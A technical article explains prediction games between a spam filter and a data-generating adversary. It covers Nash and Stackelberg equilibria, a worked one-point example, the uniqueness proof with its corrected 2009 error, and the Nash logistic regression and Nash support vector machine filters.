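# Stackelberg and Nash Prediction Games Between a Learner and a Data-Generating Adversary

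## The game between a learner and a data generator

A prediction game is a mathematical model of a contest between a learner and a data generator. The learner chooses a predictive model, such as the weights of a spam filter. The data generator can change the data to which that model will be applied, but incurs a penalty for doing so. Each player tries to minimize its own objective function, which depends on both players' choices. Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer developed prediction games at the University of Potsdam in a series of papers that began in 2007, with spam filtering as their running example, and later work still starts from their definitions.

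An email provider fits a spam filter to labeled past messages. Under the usual theory of machine learning, the filter will do about as well on new mail as on old if both come from the same probability distribution. Spam violates this condition because senders write their message templates to score low with the filters they expect. They then pass the templates to botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send the mail. Future spam therefore depends on the current filter. Senders still have a reason to keep messages readable, because a message earns nothing if nobody can tell what is for sale, even if it gets through. Brückner's doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games* (2012), lists credit-card fraud, network intrusion, denial-of-service attacks and drug resistance as other such problems. In drug resistance, the "adversary" is a population of viruses or bacteria that mutates in response to the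 drugs a model recommends.

### Spam as a game, and learning for the worst case

Treating a filter and its evader as players predates the Potsdam papers by a few years. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave a classifier a utility for each message it labels correctly and a penalty for each mistake. Their adversary gains utility whenever a malicious message gets through, loses utility for every feature it changes, and cannot alter legitimate mail. The classifier is naive Bayes, which adds up the words' log-odds scores and labels the message spam if the sum passes a threshold. The adversary must find the changes that bring the sum below the threshold with the smallest loss of utility, and make them only if that loss is less than the gain from getting through. This problem is related to the knapsack problem and is NP-hard, but Dalvi and colleagues solved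 it to any desired precision by rounding the scores and using dynamic programming.

The classifier moves next. For each incoming message, it computes the probability that a spammer would send exactly that text, counting every original spam message for which the text would be the lowest-cost disguise. The test corpus had 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. All the counts below are for the mildest of three penalties on blocking legitimate mail. Plain naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before any tampering, and all 481 once the adversary could add up to 20 words to each. The classifier that allowed for the tampering missed 93. When the adversary could only replace words with synonyms, naive Bayes missed 408 and the adversary-aware classifier missed 164. These conditions favoured the defender, because the classifier was given the adversary's cost function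 and the adversary assumed that the classifier made no allowance for tampering.

Each player here replies only once to the other's last move, so it is unclear where further replies would lead. Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for more rounds, with an adversary that kept modelling its opponent as naive Bayes. Play never settled, and the classifier's utility alternated between two values. Spammers added "good" words to their mail, the next filter learned that these words now occurred in spam, the spammers dropped them, and the words became good again.

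A natural solution to the game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Dalvi and colleagues considered this approach but decided against it. They proved that an equilibrium exists in the special case where every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but finding it requires the probability of every possible message. In general, brute force is infeasible because $n$ yes-or-no features give $2^n$ messages and $2^{2^n}$ ways of labelling them, and the best known algorithms take time exponential in the number of strategies. Dalvi and colleagues also thought it "highly unrealistic" to assume that the opponent plays optimally.

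Other researchers assumed that the data generator aims to do the learner as much damage as possible. This makes the game zero-sum, meaning that one player's loss is the other's gain. The learner then needs only its own cost function, and minimizes the largest value that the adversary can force on it. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) traces this line of work back to the minimax probability machine of Lanckriet and colleagues (2002), a classifier that takes the mean and covariance of each class as given and minimizes the greatest possible probability of error. El Ghaoui and colleagues (2003) instead let each training point lie anywhere in a box and trained against the worst position, while Globerson and Roweis (2006) let the adversary delete features.

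The Potsdam objection is that real adversaries have goals other than maximizing a provider's error rate. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, and that profit is not simply the negative of the provider's accuracy. A learner who prepares for a purely malicious adversary gives up accuracy to guard against moves that nobody has a reason to make. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) also has the player who moves second maximize its own utility, which need not oppose the first player's.

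### The two cost functions

Ideally each player would minimize its expected cost on future mail. Neither can compute that, because nobody knows the future distribution. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, therefore describe the data generator's move by its effect on the past. The training sample is $D=\{(x_i,y_i)\}_{i=1}^n$, where $x_i$ is a message and $y_i$ its label, $+1$ or $-1$. The data generator turns it into an altered sample $\dot D=\{(\dot x_i,y_i)\}_{i=1}^n$, with new messages and the old labels. The learner, player $-1$, and the data generator, player $+1$, then have the costs

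$$\hat\theta_{-1}(w,\dot D)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_{-1,i}\,\ell_{-1}\big(f_w(\dot x_i),y_i\big)+\rho_{-1}\,\hat\Omega_{-1}(w),$$

$$\hat\theta_{+1}(w,\dot D)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_{+1,i}\,\ell_{+1}\big(f_w(\dot x_i),y_i\big)+\rho_{+1}\,\hat\Omega_{+1}(D,\dot D).$$

The score $f_w(x)=w^{\top}\phi(x)$ combines a feature map $\phi$, which turns a message into a vector of numbers (for example, indicating which words it contains), with a weight vector $w$, which the learner chooses. The sign of the score determines the predicted class. Given the true label, the loss $\ell_{-1}$ measures how bad the score is for the learner, and $\ell_{+1}$ measures how bad it is for the data generator, which fails when a spam message is recognized.

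The factors $c_{v,i}$ are positive, sum to one for each player, and set how much each message matters. A provider may weight legitimate mail heavily, since blocking a customer's business letter does more harm than storing one more advertisement. Brückner and Scheffer merge all senders, honest and abusive, into a single data generator, on the grounds that senders do not compete with one another. The data generator's factors reflect how much is at stake for different senders. The merger is one reason the game is not zero-sum, since an honest sender and the provider both lose when the filter blocks a legitimate message.

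The term $\hat\Omega_{-1}(w)$ in the learner's cost function is a regularizer, which penalizes complicated models. Brückner and Scheffer use half the squared length of the weight vector, $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$. The regularizer is meant to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the sample. This matters more than usual here because $\dot D$ is a hypothetical reworking of old mail, and the real test messages arrive only after both players have committed to their moves.

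The last term, $\hat\Omega_{+1}(D,\dot D)$, is the transformation cost, what the data generator pays for moving the data away from their original form. Brückner and Scheffer take the average squared distance in feature space,

$$\hat\Omega_{+1}(D,\dot D)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tfrac12\,\|\phi(\dot x_i)-\phi(x_i)\|^2 .$$

The positive parameters $\rho_{-1}$ and $\rho_{+1}$ set the weight of each player's second term relative to its losses. A large $\rho_{+1}$ describes a sender for whom changes are expensive, and as it grows the game approaches ordinary learning on unchanged data. The squared distance is mathematically convenient, but it is only a proxy for the sales a spammer loses by rewording an offer. Two rewordings at the same distance from the original can differ considerably in how well they sell. The learner must also estimate $\rho_{+1}$ without seeing the sender's financial records.

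### What counts as a solution

Since either player's cost depends on what the other does, "the best filter" has no meaning until one says how the other player will act. The basic notion is the best response: a choice that minimizes a player's cost given the other player's choice. A best response need not be unique. It will be if the cost function is strongly convex in the player's own choice, which means that its curvature never falls below some positive constant $\mu$. For a differentiable function $h$ this says

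$$h(u)\ \ge\ h(v)+\nabla h(v)^{\top}(u-v)+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|u-v\|^2\quad\text{for all }u,v,$$

and such a function has at most one minimizer on a convex set. The squared penalties above are strongly convex, and adding one to a convex loss makes the sum strongly convex too.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(w^*,\dot D^*)$ in which each choice is a best response to the other:

$$\hat\theta_{-1}(w^*,\dot D^*)=\min_{w}\hat\theta_{-1}(w,\dot D^*),\qquad \hat\theta_{+1}(w^*,\dot D^*)=\min_{\dot D}\hat\theta_{+1}(w^*,\dot D).$$

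A Nash equilibrium is the solution when the players choose at the same time. Brückner's example is filtering outgoing mail. A sender whose message trips the filter is likely to lose the account at once, and a provider that lets spam out may find its servers on other providers' blocklists, so neither has much chance to observe the other before acting.

According to Brückner and colleagues, playing this way is rational only if both players know both cost functions and both sets of possible actions, both minimize their own costs, and there is exactly one equilibrium. If there are two equilibria and each player aims for a different one, the resulting combination of actions can be arbitrarily bad for both. The work on Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine is mainly about conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium.

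The definition so far covers pure strategies, where each player makes a single fixed choice. In a mixed strategy, a player chooses a probability distribution over the choices and draws from it. Some games have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016) give a small example from intrusion detection, in which an attacker decides whether to attack and a defender decides whether to monitor. If the defender monitors, the attacker does better by staying quiet, but then the defender does better by not monitoring. If the defender doesn't monitor, the attacker does better by attacking, but then the defender does better by monitoring. No pair of fixed choices is therefore stable. Suppose the attacker gains 1 from an undetected attack and loses 1 if caught, while the defender gains 1 by catching an attack, loses 1 by missing one, and loses 1 by monitoring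 when there is no attack. In the mixed equilibrium, the attacker attacks with probability 1/3 and the defender monitors with probability 1/2, which leaves each player indifferent between its two options. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) applies mixed strategies to classifiers and altered data.

Often the players do not choose at the same time. A security company that ships a filter to its customers' computers every few weeks gives senders all the time they need to study it. Here the learner is the leader and the data generator the follower. Write $\dot D_w$ for the set of the data generator's best responses to $w$. Brückner and Scheffer define the learner's part of a Stackelberg equilibrium as

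$$w^*\in\arg\min_{w}\ \max_{\dot D\in\dot D_w}\hat\theta_{-1}(w,\dot D),$$

and the equilibrium consists of $w^*$ together with a best response to it. The leader minimizes its cost after allowing for the reply, so one optimization problem sits inside another, a structure known as a bilevel program.

When several responses are equally good for the follower, the inner maximum selects the one that is worst for the leader, which gives the pessimistic solution. The general definition in Brückner's thesis instead minimizes over the tied responses, which breaks ties in the leader's favour and gives the optimistic solution. With the squared transformation cost and a convex loss $\ell_{+1}$, the two solutions agree because the follower has only one best response in feature space.

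The Stackelberg game assumes a fully informed data generator, which Brückner and colleagues call pessimistic because providers do not publish their defences. Brückner and Scheffer counter that senders can probe a filter with test messages, and that a learner who plays the Nash strategy against an informed opponent has no guarantee. Still, the Stackelberg game is not clearly the more cautious choice, because it also requires the leader to know a lot about the adversary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a leader without the adversary's exact costs and possible actions will anticipate the wrong reply.

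Brückner also considers the case where the data generator moves first and the learner sees the new messages, without labels, before choosing a model. A server that filters incoming mail is in this position. This order of play removes the strategic element and leaves the statistical problem of learning when training and test data have different distributions.

### One data point, worked in full

A game with one data point and one weight is small enough to solve by hand, and its Nash and Stackelberg solutions differ. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe a real filter. Both players have squared losses, as in the games studied in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021).

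Let the data point be $x=1$ with true label $y=1$. The learner chooses a number $w$ and predicts $wx'$, where $x'$ is the altered data point. Its cost is $(wx'-1)^2$. The data generator would like the prediction to be $z=0$, and its cost is

$$(wx'-0)^2+g\,(x'-1)^2,\qquad g=1 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $x'$ to zero gives $w^2x'+x'-1=0$, so the best response is $x'=1/(1+w^2)$. The data generator shrinks the feature more as the learner puts more weight on it.

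If the learner leads, it knows that a weight $w$ will produce the prediction $w/(1+w^2)$. This prediction is largest at $w=1$, where it equals 0.5, so the learner's lowest possible loss is $(0.5-1)^2=0.25$. Suppose instead that the learner assumes the generator is purely malicious and can move $x'$ without limit. Any nonzero weight then exposes the learner to unlimited loss, so it picks $w=0$, always predicts 0, and has a loss of 1.

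Now let the two choose at the same time. The learner's best response to a given positive $x'$ is $w=1/x'$, which makes the prediction exactly right. In an equilibrium both best-response equations must hold, and substituting one into the other gives

$$w=1+w^2 .$$

This equation has no real solution, and the data generator never chooses $x'=0$, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. If the players take turns replying to each other, starting from $w=1$, the weight grows to 2, 5, 26 and then 677. At each step the learner fits the last data point perfectly, and the data generator shrinks the feature again.

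Bounding the learner's weights can guarantee that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is a good one for either player. If the weights must lie between $-10$ and $10$, the escalation stops at $w=10$, where the data generator's best response is $x'=1/101$. The learner's best reply would be $w=101$, but the limit keeps it at 10. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and both players do badly. The prediction is about 0.10 and the learner's loss is about 0.81, while the data generator's cost is 0.99, compared with 0.50 when the learner led with $w=1$. The location of the equilibrium also depends more on the chosen limit than on the spam problem. With a limit of 2 the learner ends at $w=2$ and loses 0.36, and with a limit of 100 it ends at $w=100$ and loses 0.98.

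A regularizer works differently. Add a penalty of $0.25w^2$ to the learner's cost, and its best response becomes

$$w=\frac{x'}{x'^2+0.25}.$$

However small the data generator makes $x'$, this expression never exceeds 1, so the learner no longer chases the vanishing feature. In the terms introduced above, the curvature of the learner's squared loss in $w$ is $2x'^2$, which sinks towards zero as $x'$ does; the penalty adds 0.5 and makes the cost strongly convex with a constant that does not depend on the opponent. Combining the two best responses now leads to

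$$(w-1)(w^4+w^3+3w^2-w+4)=0 .$$

The second factor is positive for every real $w$, so $w=1$ is the only solution and the Nash equilibrium is unique. The data generator plays $x'=0.5$, and the learner's cost is $0.25+0.25=0.50$. The general theorem of Brückner and colleagues requires both devices, strongly convex regularizers and closed, bounded, convex action sets, along with smooth convex losses. Under these conditions, it guarantees at least one Nash equilibrium. In the toy game the penalty alone is enough because it confines the learner's sensible choices to a bounded range.

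With the same penalty, a learner who leads minimizes

$$\Big(\frac{w}{1+w^2}-1\Big)^2+0.25\,w^2,$$

and the minimum lies at about $w=0.64$, with a cost of about 0.40.

| Rules of the game | $w$ | $x'$ | Prediction | Learner's cost | Data generator's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, learner leads | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| No penalty, simultaneous | none | none | none | none | none |
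| $w$ limited to $[-10,10]$, simultaneous | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Penalty $0.25w^2$, simultaneous | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Penalty $0.25w^2$, learner leads | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The leader's advantage in the last two rows reflects a general result. Whenever the follower has exactly one best response to each $w$, a leader can commit to the Nash weight and receive the Nash reply, so it never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium and may do better. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of learning problems in which a model changes its own data, also describes the first move as an advantage. In this example, the leader accepts a slightly worse prediction than at the Nash equilibrium, 0.45 against 0.50, in return for a smaller distortion and a smaller penalty. Even a learner who ignores the adversary and fits the original point, with the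 penalty included, does better than at the Nash equilibrium. It chooses $w=0.8$ and has a cost of 0.42 after the data generator's reply, only slightly more than the leader's optimum.

The learner keeps this advantage only while it stays committed to its weight. Once the data generator has settled on $x'\approx0.71$, a learner free to retrain would raise its weight from 0.64 to about 0.94 and cut its cost to 0.33. The data generator would then adapt to the new weight, and after a few more rounds the two would reach $w=1$, with the learner's cost at 0.50. Brückner and colleagues likewise recommend treating real filtering as a repeated simultaneous game when the learner can add each new batch of messages to its training data and update the model.

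## Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine

Brückner and colleagues found conditions under which a prediction game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. They also built two spam filters, Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine, that can meet these conditions. Their theorem replaces an earlier one with an error in its proof, which Brückner and Scheffer published in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009).

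To shorten the notation, let $x_i$ and $\dot x_i$ now stand for the feature vectors of the $i$-th message before and after the data generator changes it, so the filter's score is $w^{\top}\dot x_i$. The data generator's move is the list $\dot x=(\dot x_1,\dots,\dot x_n)$.

### Why an equilibrium exists

A Nash equilibrium exists under the conditions named in the one-point example: the losses are convex and twice continuously differentiable, the regularizers are strongly convex (the data generator's is its transformation cost), and the action sets are convex and compact (closed and bounded).

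The score is linear in $w$ when the messages are fixed and linear in $\dot x_i$ when the filter is fixed. Since a convex loss of a linear score is convex, each player's cost is convex in that player's own move, though generally not in both moves together. The strongly convex regularizer ensures that there is at most one minimizer, and compactness ensures that one exists. Each player therefore has exactly one best response to any move of the other, and this response changes continuously with the other's move.

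Replacing each move in a pair $(w,\dot x)$ with the best response to the other defines a continuous map from the set of all pairs to itself. This set is compact and convex, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the map leaves at least one pair unchanged. Each move in that pair is a best response to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. This argument does not use the second derivatives, which matter only for uniqueness.

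Brückner illustrates the case where each player picks a number between 0 and 1. One player's best responses form a curve from the bottom to the top of a square, and the other player's form a curve from left to right, so the two curves must cross. In his drawing they cross three times, and one of these equilibria is worse for both players than another. The learner therefore needs the equilibrium to be unique as well as to exist.

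Of these conditions, the convex action set fits real email worst, because it allows a message to contain 0.4 of a word, while a real message either contains the word or doesn't. Brückner and colleagues expect that these extra moves for the data generator typically make the filter more defensive than is optimal, but still less defensive than one trained for the worst case.

### Why there is only one

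The proof of uniqueness begins by splitting the data generator into $n$ players, one for each message, so that the game has $n+1$ players including the learner. The $n$ players all minimize the same cost function $\hat\theta_{+1}$, but each controls only its own $\dot x_i$. The split does not change the equilibria. Because $\hat\theta_{+1}$ is convex and smooth in $\dot x$, and the values allowed for one message do not depend on the others, if no change to a single message lowers the cost, then no joint change does either. The split lets the proof give each message its own weight.

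With positive weights $r_0,\dots,r_n$, stack the gradient of each player's cost with respect to its own move:

$$g_r(w,\dot x)=\begin{bmatrix} r_0\nabla_w\hat\theta_{-1}(w,\dot x)\\ r_1\nabla_{\dot x_1}\hat\theta_{+1}(w,\dot x)\\ \vdots\\ r_n\nabla_{\dot x_n}\hat\theta_{+1}(w,\dot x)\end{bmatrix}.$$

This vector is the pseudo-gradient. It looks like an ordinary gradient, but its entries come from different cost functions, and in general no single function has it as its gradient. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium is unique if the game satisfies a strict form of concavity. For players who minimize costs, the corresponding condition is that the pseudo-gradient is strictly monotone. Writing $a$ and $a'$ for two different combinations of moves, this means

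$$\big(g_r(a)-g_r(a')\big)^{\top}(a-a')>0 .$$

Strict monotonicity rules out a second equilibrium. Suppose $a$ and $a'$ are two different equilibria. No player can lower its cost by moving a little from $a$ towards $a'$, so $g_r(a)^{\top}(a'-a)\ge 0$. Likewise, $g_r(a')^{\top}(a-a')\ge 0$. Adding the two inequalities gives $(g_r(a)-g_r(a'))^{\top}(a-a')\le 0$, which contradicts strict monotonicity.

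Brückner and colleagues check strict monotonicity by differentiating the pseudo-gradient, which gives a square matrix $J_r$ called the pseudo-Jacobian. The pseudo-gradient is strictly monotone if $J_r$ is positive definite at every combination of moves, meaning that $z^{\top}J_r z>0$ for every non-zero vector $z$. In the rest of the proof, they look for conditions on the costs that make $J_r$ positive definite.

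The simplest case has one message with one feature, cost factors of 1 and the squared penalties introduced earlier. If the two losses have the same second derivative $\ell''$, the pseudo-Jacobian is

$$J=\ell''\begin{bmatrix}\dot x^2&\dot x w\\ \dot x w&w^2\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}\rho_{-1}&\ell'_{-1}\\ \ell'_{+1}&\rho_{+1}\end{bmatrix}.$$

For any $z=(z_0,z_1)$, the matrix with $\ell''$ contributes $\ell''(\dot x z_0+w z_1)^2$, which is never negative. The other matrix is positive definite exactly when

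$$\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}>\Big(\frac{\ell'_{-1}+\ell'_{+1}}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

So to guarantee a unique equilibrium, the penalties must outweigh the average slope of the two losses. Small penalties are enough when the players want to push the score in opposite directions, because the slopes partly cancel. If both want to push it the same way, the slopes add up and the penalties must be larger.

With many messages and general regularizers, $J_r$ is the sum of three matrices. $J^{(1)}_r$ contains all the second derivatives of the losses. $J^{(2)}_r$ contains their first derivatives, along with the minimum curvature of the regularizers on its diagonal. $J^{(3)}_r$ contains any curvature of the regularizers beyond that minimum, so it is zero for the squared penalties, whose curvature is constant. The proof sets $r_0=1$ and $r_i=c_{-1,i}/c_{+1,i}$, the ratio of the two players' cost factors for message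 $i$, and uses one further assumption for each of the three matrices.

For $J^{(1)}_r$, the two losses must have equal second derivatives at every score. The chosen weights then make the matrix symmetric, and

$$z^{\top}J^{(1)}_r z=\sum_{i=1}^n c_{-1,i}\,\ell''_i\,\big(z_0^{\top}\dot x_i+z_i^{\top}w\big)^2\ \ge\ 0 .$$

If the learner's curvature $a$ differs from the data generator's curvature $b$, the quadratic form of the corresponding matrix in the one-message case takes negative values whenever neither $w$ nor $\dot x$ is zero. Brückner and colleagues call equal curvature "a crucial restriction". It is easy to meet in the common case where the learner's loss depends only on the product of label and score, as the logistic loss does, because the data generator can then have the same loss with the sign of the score reversed.

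For $J^{(2)}_r$, the regularization parameters must satisfy

$$\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}>\frac{\tau^2}{\lambda_{-1}\lambda_{+1}}\sum_{i=1}^n c_{-1,i}\,c_{+1,i},\qquad \tau=\sup\tfrac12\big|\ell'_{-1}+\ell'_{+1}\big| .$$

Here $\lambda_{-1}$ and $\lambda_{+1}$ are the smallest curvatures of the two regularizers, and the supremum runs over all possible messages, filters and labels. Compactness is useful again here, because it keeps $\tau$ finite. The bound comes from calculating the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of $J^{(2)}_r$ after a rescaling. The smallest of them is positive exactly when

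$$\sum_{i=1}^n c_{-1,i}\,c_{+1,i}\big(\ell'_{-1,i}+\ell'_{+1,i}\big)^2<4\,\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}\lambda_{-1}\lambda_{+1},$$

and replacing every slope by its largest possible value gives the condition above.

For $J^{(3)}_r$, either the players must have the same cost factor for each message, or the marginal cost of changing one message must not depend on changes to the others. Otherwise, multiplying the blocks by different weights $r_i$ could make the curvature of the transformation cost lose its definiteness. The squared distance satisfies the second condition because it is a sum of one cost per message. If a spammer incurred a single cost for rewriting a template shared by many messages, the cost would not be separable, and the players would need equal cost factors.

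Under these assumptions, $J^{(1)}_r$ and $J^{(3)}_r$ are positive semidefinite and $J^{(2)}_r$ is positive definite. The sum of all three is therefore positive definite, so the equilibrium is unique.

### The error in the 2009 proof

Brückner and Scheffer had already split the pseudo-Jacobian into summands in 2009. They showed that every eigenvalue of two summands had a positive real part and concluded that the sum was positive definite, which does not follow. Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found the mistake in 2010, according to the preprint by Brückner and colleagues.

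For symmetric matrices the argument would have been sound. The pseudo-Jacobian is generally not symmetric, because the learner's gradient and the data generator's gradient react differently to each other's moves. Two small matrices show what can go wrong:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\4&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad A+B=\begin{bmatrix}2&4\\4&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $A$ and $B$ are all 1, but $A+B$ has eigenvalues 6 and $-2$. $A$ is also not positive definite, since $z=(1,-1)$ gives $z^{\top}Az=-2$. The 2009 proof had two gaps, because the sum of two matrices with positive eigenvalues can have a negative eigenvalue, and a non-symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues need not be positive definite.

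Kanzow joined the other two to repair the proof. Brückner and colleagues introduce the new proof by saying that they have "unproven" the earlier claims. It uses quadratic forms throughout, and these do add, because $z^{\top}(A+B)z = z^{\top}Az+z^{\top}Bz$ whether or not the matrices are symmetric.

### The two filters

In a spam filter, the learner would ideally count its mistakes, and the data generator would count the messages that the filter blocks. Such counts jump from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so they are neither convex nor differentiable. Nash logistic regression replaces them with the logistic loss $\ell(z,y)=\log(1+e^{-yz})$, where $z$ is the score and a positive score means spam. The players' costs are

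$$\hat\theta_{-1}(w,\dot x)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_{-1,i}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_iw^{\top}\dot x_i}\big)+\frac{\rho_{-1}}2\|w\|^2,$$

$$\hat\theta_{+1}(w,\dot x)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_{+1,i}\log\!\big(1+e^{w^{\top}\dot x_i}\big)+\frac{\rho_{+1}}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|\dot x_i-x_i\|^2 .$$

The data generator's loss does not depend on the label. Honest and abusive senders both want a low score, so for legitimate mail the data generator and the learner have the same loss.

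The equilibrium conditions follow from setting the gradients to zero, provided that the action sets are large enough for their limits not to matter. With equal cost factors, $c_{v,i}=1/n$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the filter's estimated probability of spam, they are

$$w=\frac1{\rho_{-1}n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\sigma\!\big(-y_iw^{\top}\dot x_i\big)\,\dot x_i,\qquad \dot x_i=x_i-\frac{\sigma(w^{\top}\dot x_i)}{\rho_{+1}}\,w .$$

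According to the equation for $\dot x_i$, senders move each message directly against the weight vector, and they move it further when the filter assigns it a higher spam probability. For example, if $\|w\|^2=16$ and $\rho_{+1}=8$, a spam message with an original score of 3 ends up at about 1.4, and its estimated spam probability falls from 0.95 to 0.80. A legitimate message with a score of $-3$ moves only to about $-3.09$. The data generator can also rewrite legitimate mail, but it has little reason to when the filter already classifies the message as legitimate.

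In the equation for $w$, every message has a non-zero coefficient because the logistic loss never becomes completely flat. An ordinary support vector machine avoids this by using the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yz)$, which is exactly zero for messages classified correctly by a sufficient margin. Those messages drop out of the solution. The hinge loss has a corner, however, and the uniqueness proof requires second derivatives. Brückner and colleagues therefore designed a smooth substitute, the trigonometric loss:

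$$\ell(z,y)=\begin{cases}-yz,& yz<-s,\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-yz}{2}-\dfrac{s}{\pi}\cos\!\Big(\dfrac{\pi}{2s}yz\Big),& |yz|\le s,\\[6pt] 0,& yz>s.\end{cases}$$

The positive number $s$ sets the width of the smooth part. Outside it, the loss is zero for correctly classified messages and grows linearly for misclassified ones. Inside it, the second derivative is $\frac{\pi}{4s}\cos(\frac{\pi}{2s}z)$, which is the same for both labels and falls to zero at $z=\pm s$, so the pieces join smoothly. The Nash support vector machine replaces the logistic loss with this loss and leaves the rest of the game unchanged. The data generator's loss is zero for messages with scores below $-s$, so it does not change them. With equal cost factors, it shifts every message with a score above $s$ by the full $w/\rho_{+1}$.

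Both filters have losses of equal curvature and separable transformation costs, so only the bound on the parameters remains to check. The learner's regularizer has curvature $\lambda_{-1}=1$, and the transformation cost has $\lambda_{+1}=1/n$ because it is an average. No slope in either model exceeds 1 in size, so $\tau\le1$. Inserting these values leaves

$$\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}\ \ge\ n\sum_{i=1}^n c_{-1,i}\,c_{+1,i}.$$

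If all messages have the cost factor $1/n$, the sum is $n\cdot 1/n^2=1/n$, and the right-hand side is 1. The practical rule is therefore

$$\rho_{-1}\ge\frac1{\rho_{+1}} .$$

Brückner and colleagues used an adversary parameter of 8 for Nash logistic regression in most of their experiments, which requires the learner's parameter to be at least 0.125. For the Nash support vector machine, the inequality is strict because the slope of the trigonometric loss reaches 1, whereas that of the logistic loss only approaches it. They used an adversary parameter of 2 for this model, so the learner's parameter must exceed 0.5.

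Unequal cost factors can change the bound substantially. With 400 messages, the right-hand side rises to about 10 if both players put nearly all their weight on the same 40, and falls towards zero if they put nearly all of it on different messages.

Under this rule, the learner must regularize strongly when the sender can easily change its mail, because $\rho_{+1}$ is then small. Brückner and colleagues find this reasonable, since old mail is a poor guide to new mail in that case and a closely fitted filter would do badly anyway. The rule concerns only whether the equilibrium is unique, so satisfying it doesn't make the filter accurate. The learner can always satisfy it by raising $\rho_{-1}$, but raising it too far shrinks the weights towards zero, and the filter stops distinguishing spam from other mail.

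The bound is also stricter than it needs to be, because $\tau$ takes the worst value over both classes. In Nash logistic regression, the sum of the two slopes lies between $-1$ and 1 for spam, where the players disagree, and between 0 and 2 for legitimate mail, where they agree, so $\tau=1$ comes entirely from legitimate mail. For a sample with equal numbers of both classes and equal cost factors, using the separate limits in the eigenvalue condition already guarantees uniqueness for $\rho_{-1}\rho_{+1}\ge0.625$. Conditions other than strict monotonicity can also guarantee uniqueness. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) extends Rosen's condition and uses the extension to derive uniqueness for some concave games.

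### Two ways to compute the equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues offer two solvers that avoid the kind of escalation seen in the one-point example. Such escalation can occur with the obvious method, which lets the players reply to each other until nothing changes.

Inexact line search starts from the Nikaido–Isoda function, which measures how much the players could save by deviating. For a current pair $(w,\dot x)$ and alternative moves $(w',\dot x')$ it is

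$$\vartheta_r=r_0\big[\hat\theta_{-1}(w,\dot x)-\hat\theta_{-1}(w',\dot x)\big]+\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\big[\hat\theta_{+1}(w,\dot x)-\hat\theta_{+1}(w,\dot x^{(i)})\big],$$

where $\dot x^{(i)}$ is the current list with only message $i$ replaced by its alternative. Let $\bar\vartheta_r(w,\dot x)$ be the largest value that any alternative achieves. It is never negative, because the players can always stay put, and it is zero only at an equilibrium, where nobody can save anything. The search for an equilibrium thus becomes the minimization of one function whose lowest value is known in advance.

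At each iteration, the solver computes the best alternatives $\bar w$ and $\bar x$ and takes the direction from the current pair towards them. It tries the full step, then one fifth of it, then one fifth of that, and so on, and takes the first step that reduces $\bar\vartheta_r$ by a sufficient amount. Earlier work by Anna von Heusinger and Kanzow shows that a short enough step in this direction always reduces $\bar\vartheta_r$ if the pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite. This condition, which also guarantees a unique equilibrium, therefore keeps the solver from getting stuck before it reaches that equilibrium. The drawback is that the solver needs to solve optimization problems both to find the direction and to evaluate each trial step.

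Extragradient descent uses gradients instead. Write $a$ for the current pair and $a^*$ for the equilibrium, which satisfies

$$g_r(a^*)^{\top}(a-a^*)\ge0\quad\text{for all possible }a .$$

This is a variational inequality, and it states that no player can gain by a small move from $a^*$. Simply following $-g_r$ may fail, because two players who each descend their own cost can circle around the equilibrium. The solver therefore looks ahead first. It takes a gradient step, projects the result back into the action sets, and searches along the line to this point for a suitable trial point $\bar a$. It then evaluates the pseudo-gradient at $\bar a$, but applies the step to the old point:

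$$a_{\text{new}}=\Pi\big(a-\gamma\,g_r(\bar a)\big),\qquad \gamma=\frac{g_r(\bar a)^{\top}(a-\bar a)}{\|g_r(\bar a)\|^2},$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection onto the action sets. The step length has a geometric meaning. Consider the plane through $\bar a$ at right angles to $g_r(\bar a)$. Strict monotonicity places $a^*$ on one side of it, and the line search ensures that $a$ lies on the other. The step takes $a$ exactly to the plane, and so brings it closer to $a^*$ although the solver does not know where $a^*$ is. If the action sets are balls, the projection only shortens vectors that are too long.

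Line search usually needs only a few iterations, but each takes a lot of computation. Extragradient descent often needs several thousand iterations that each take little. Neither method was clearly faster in the spam trials.

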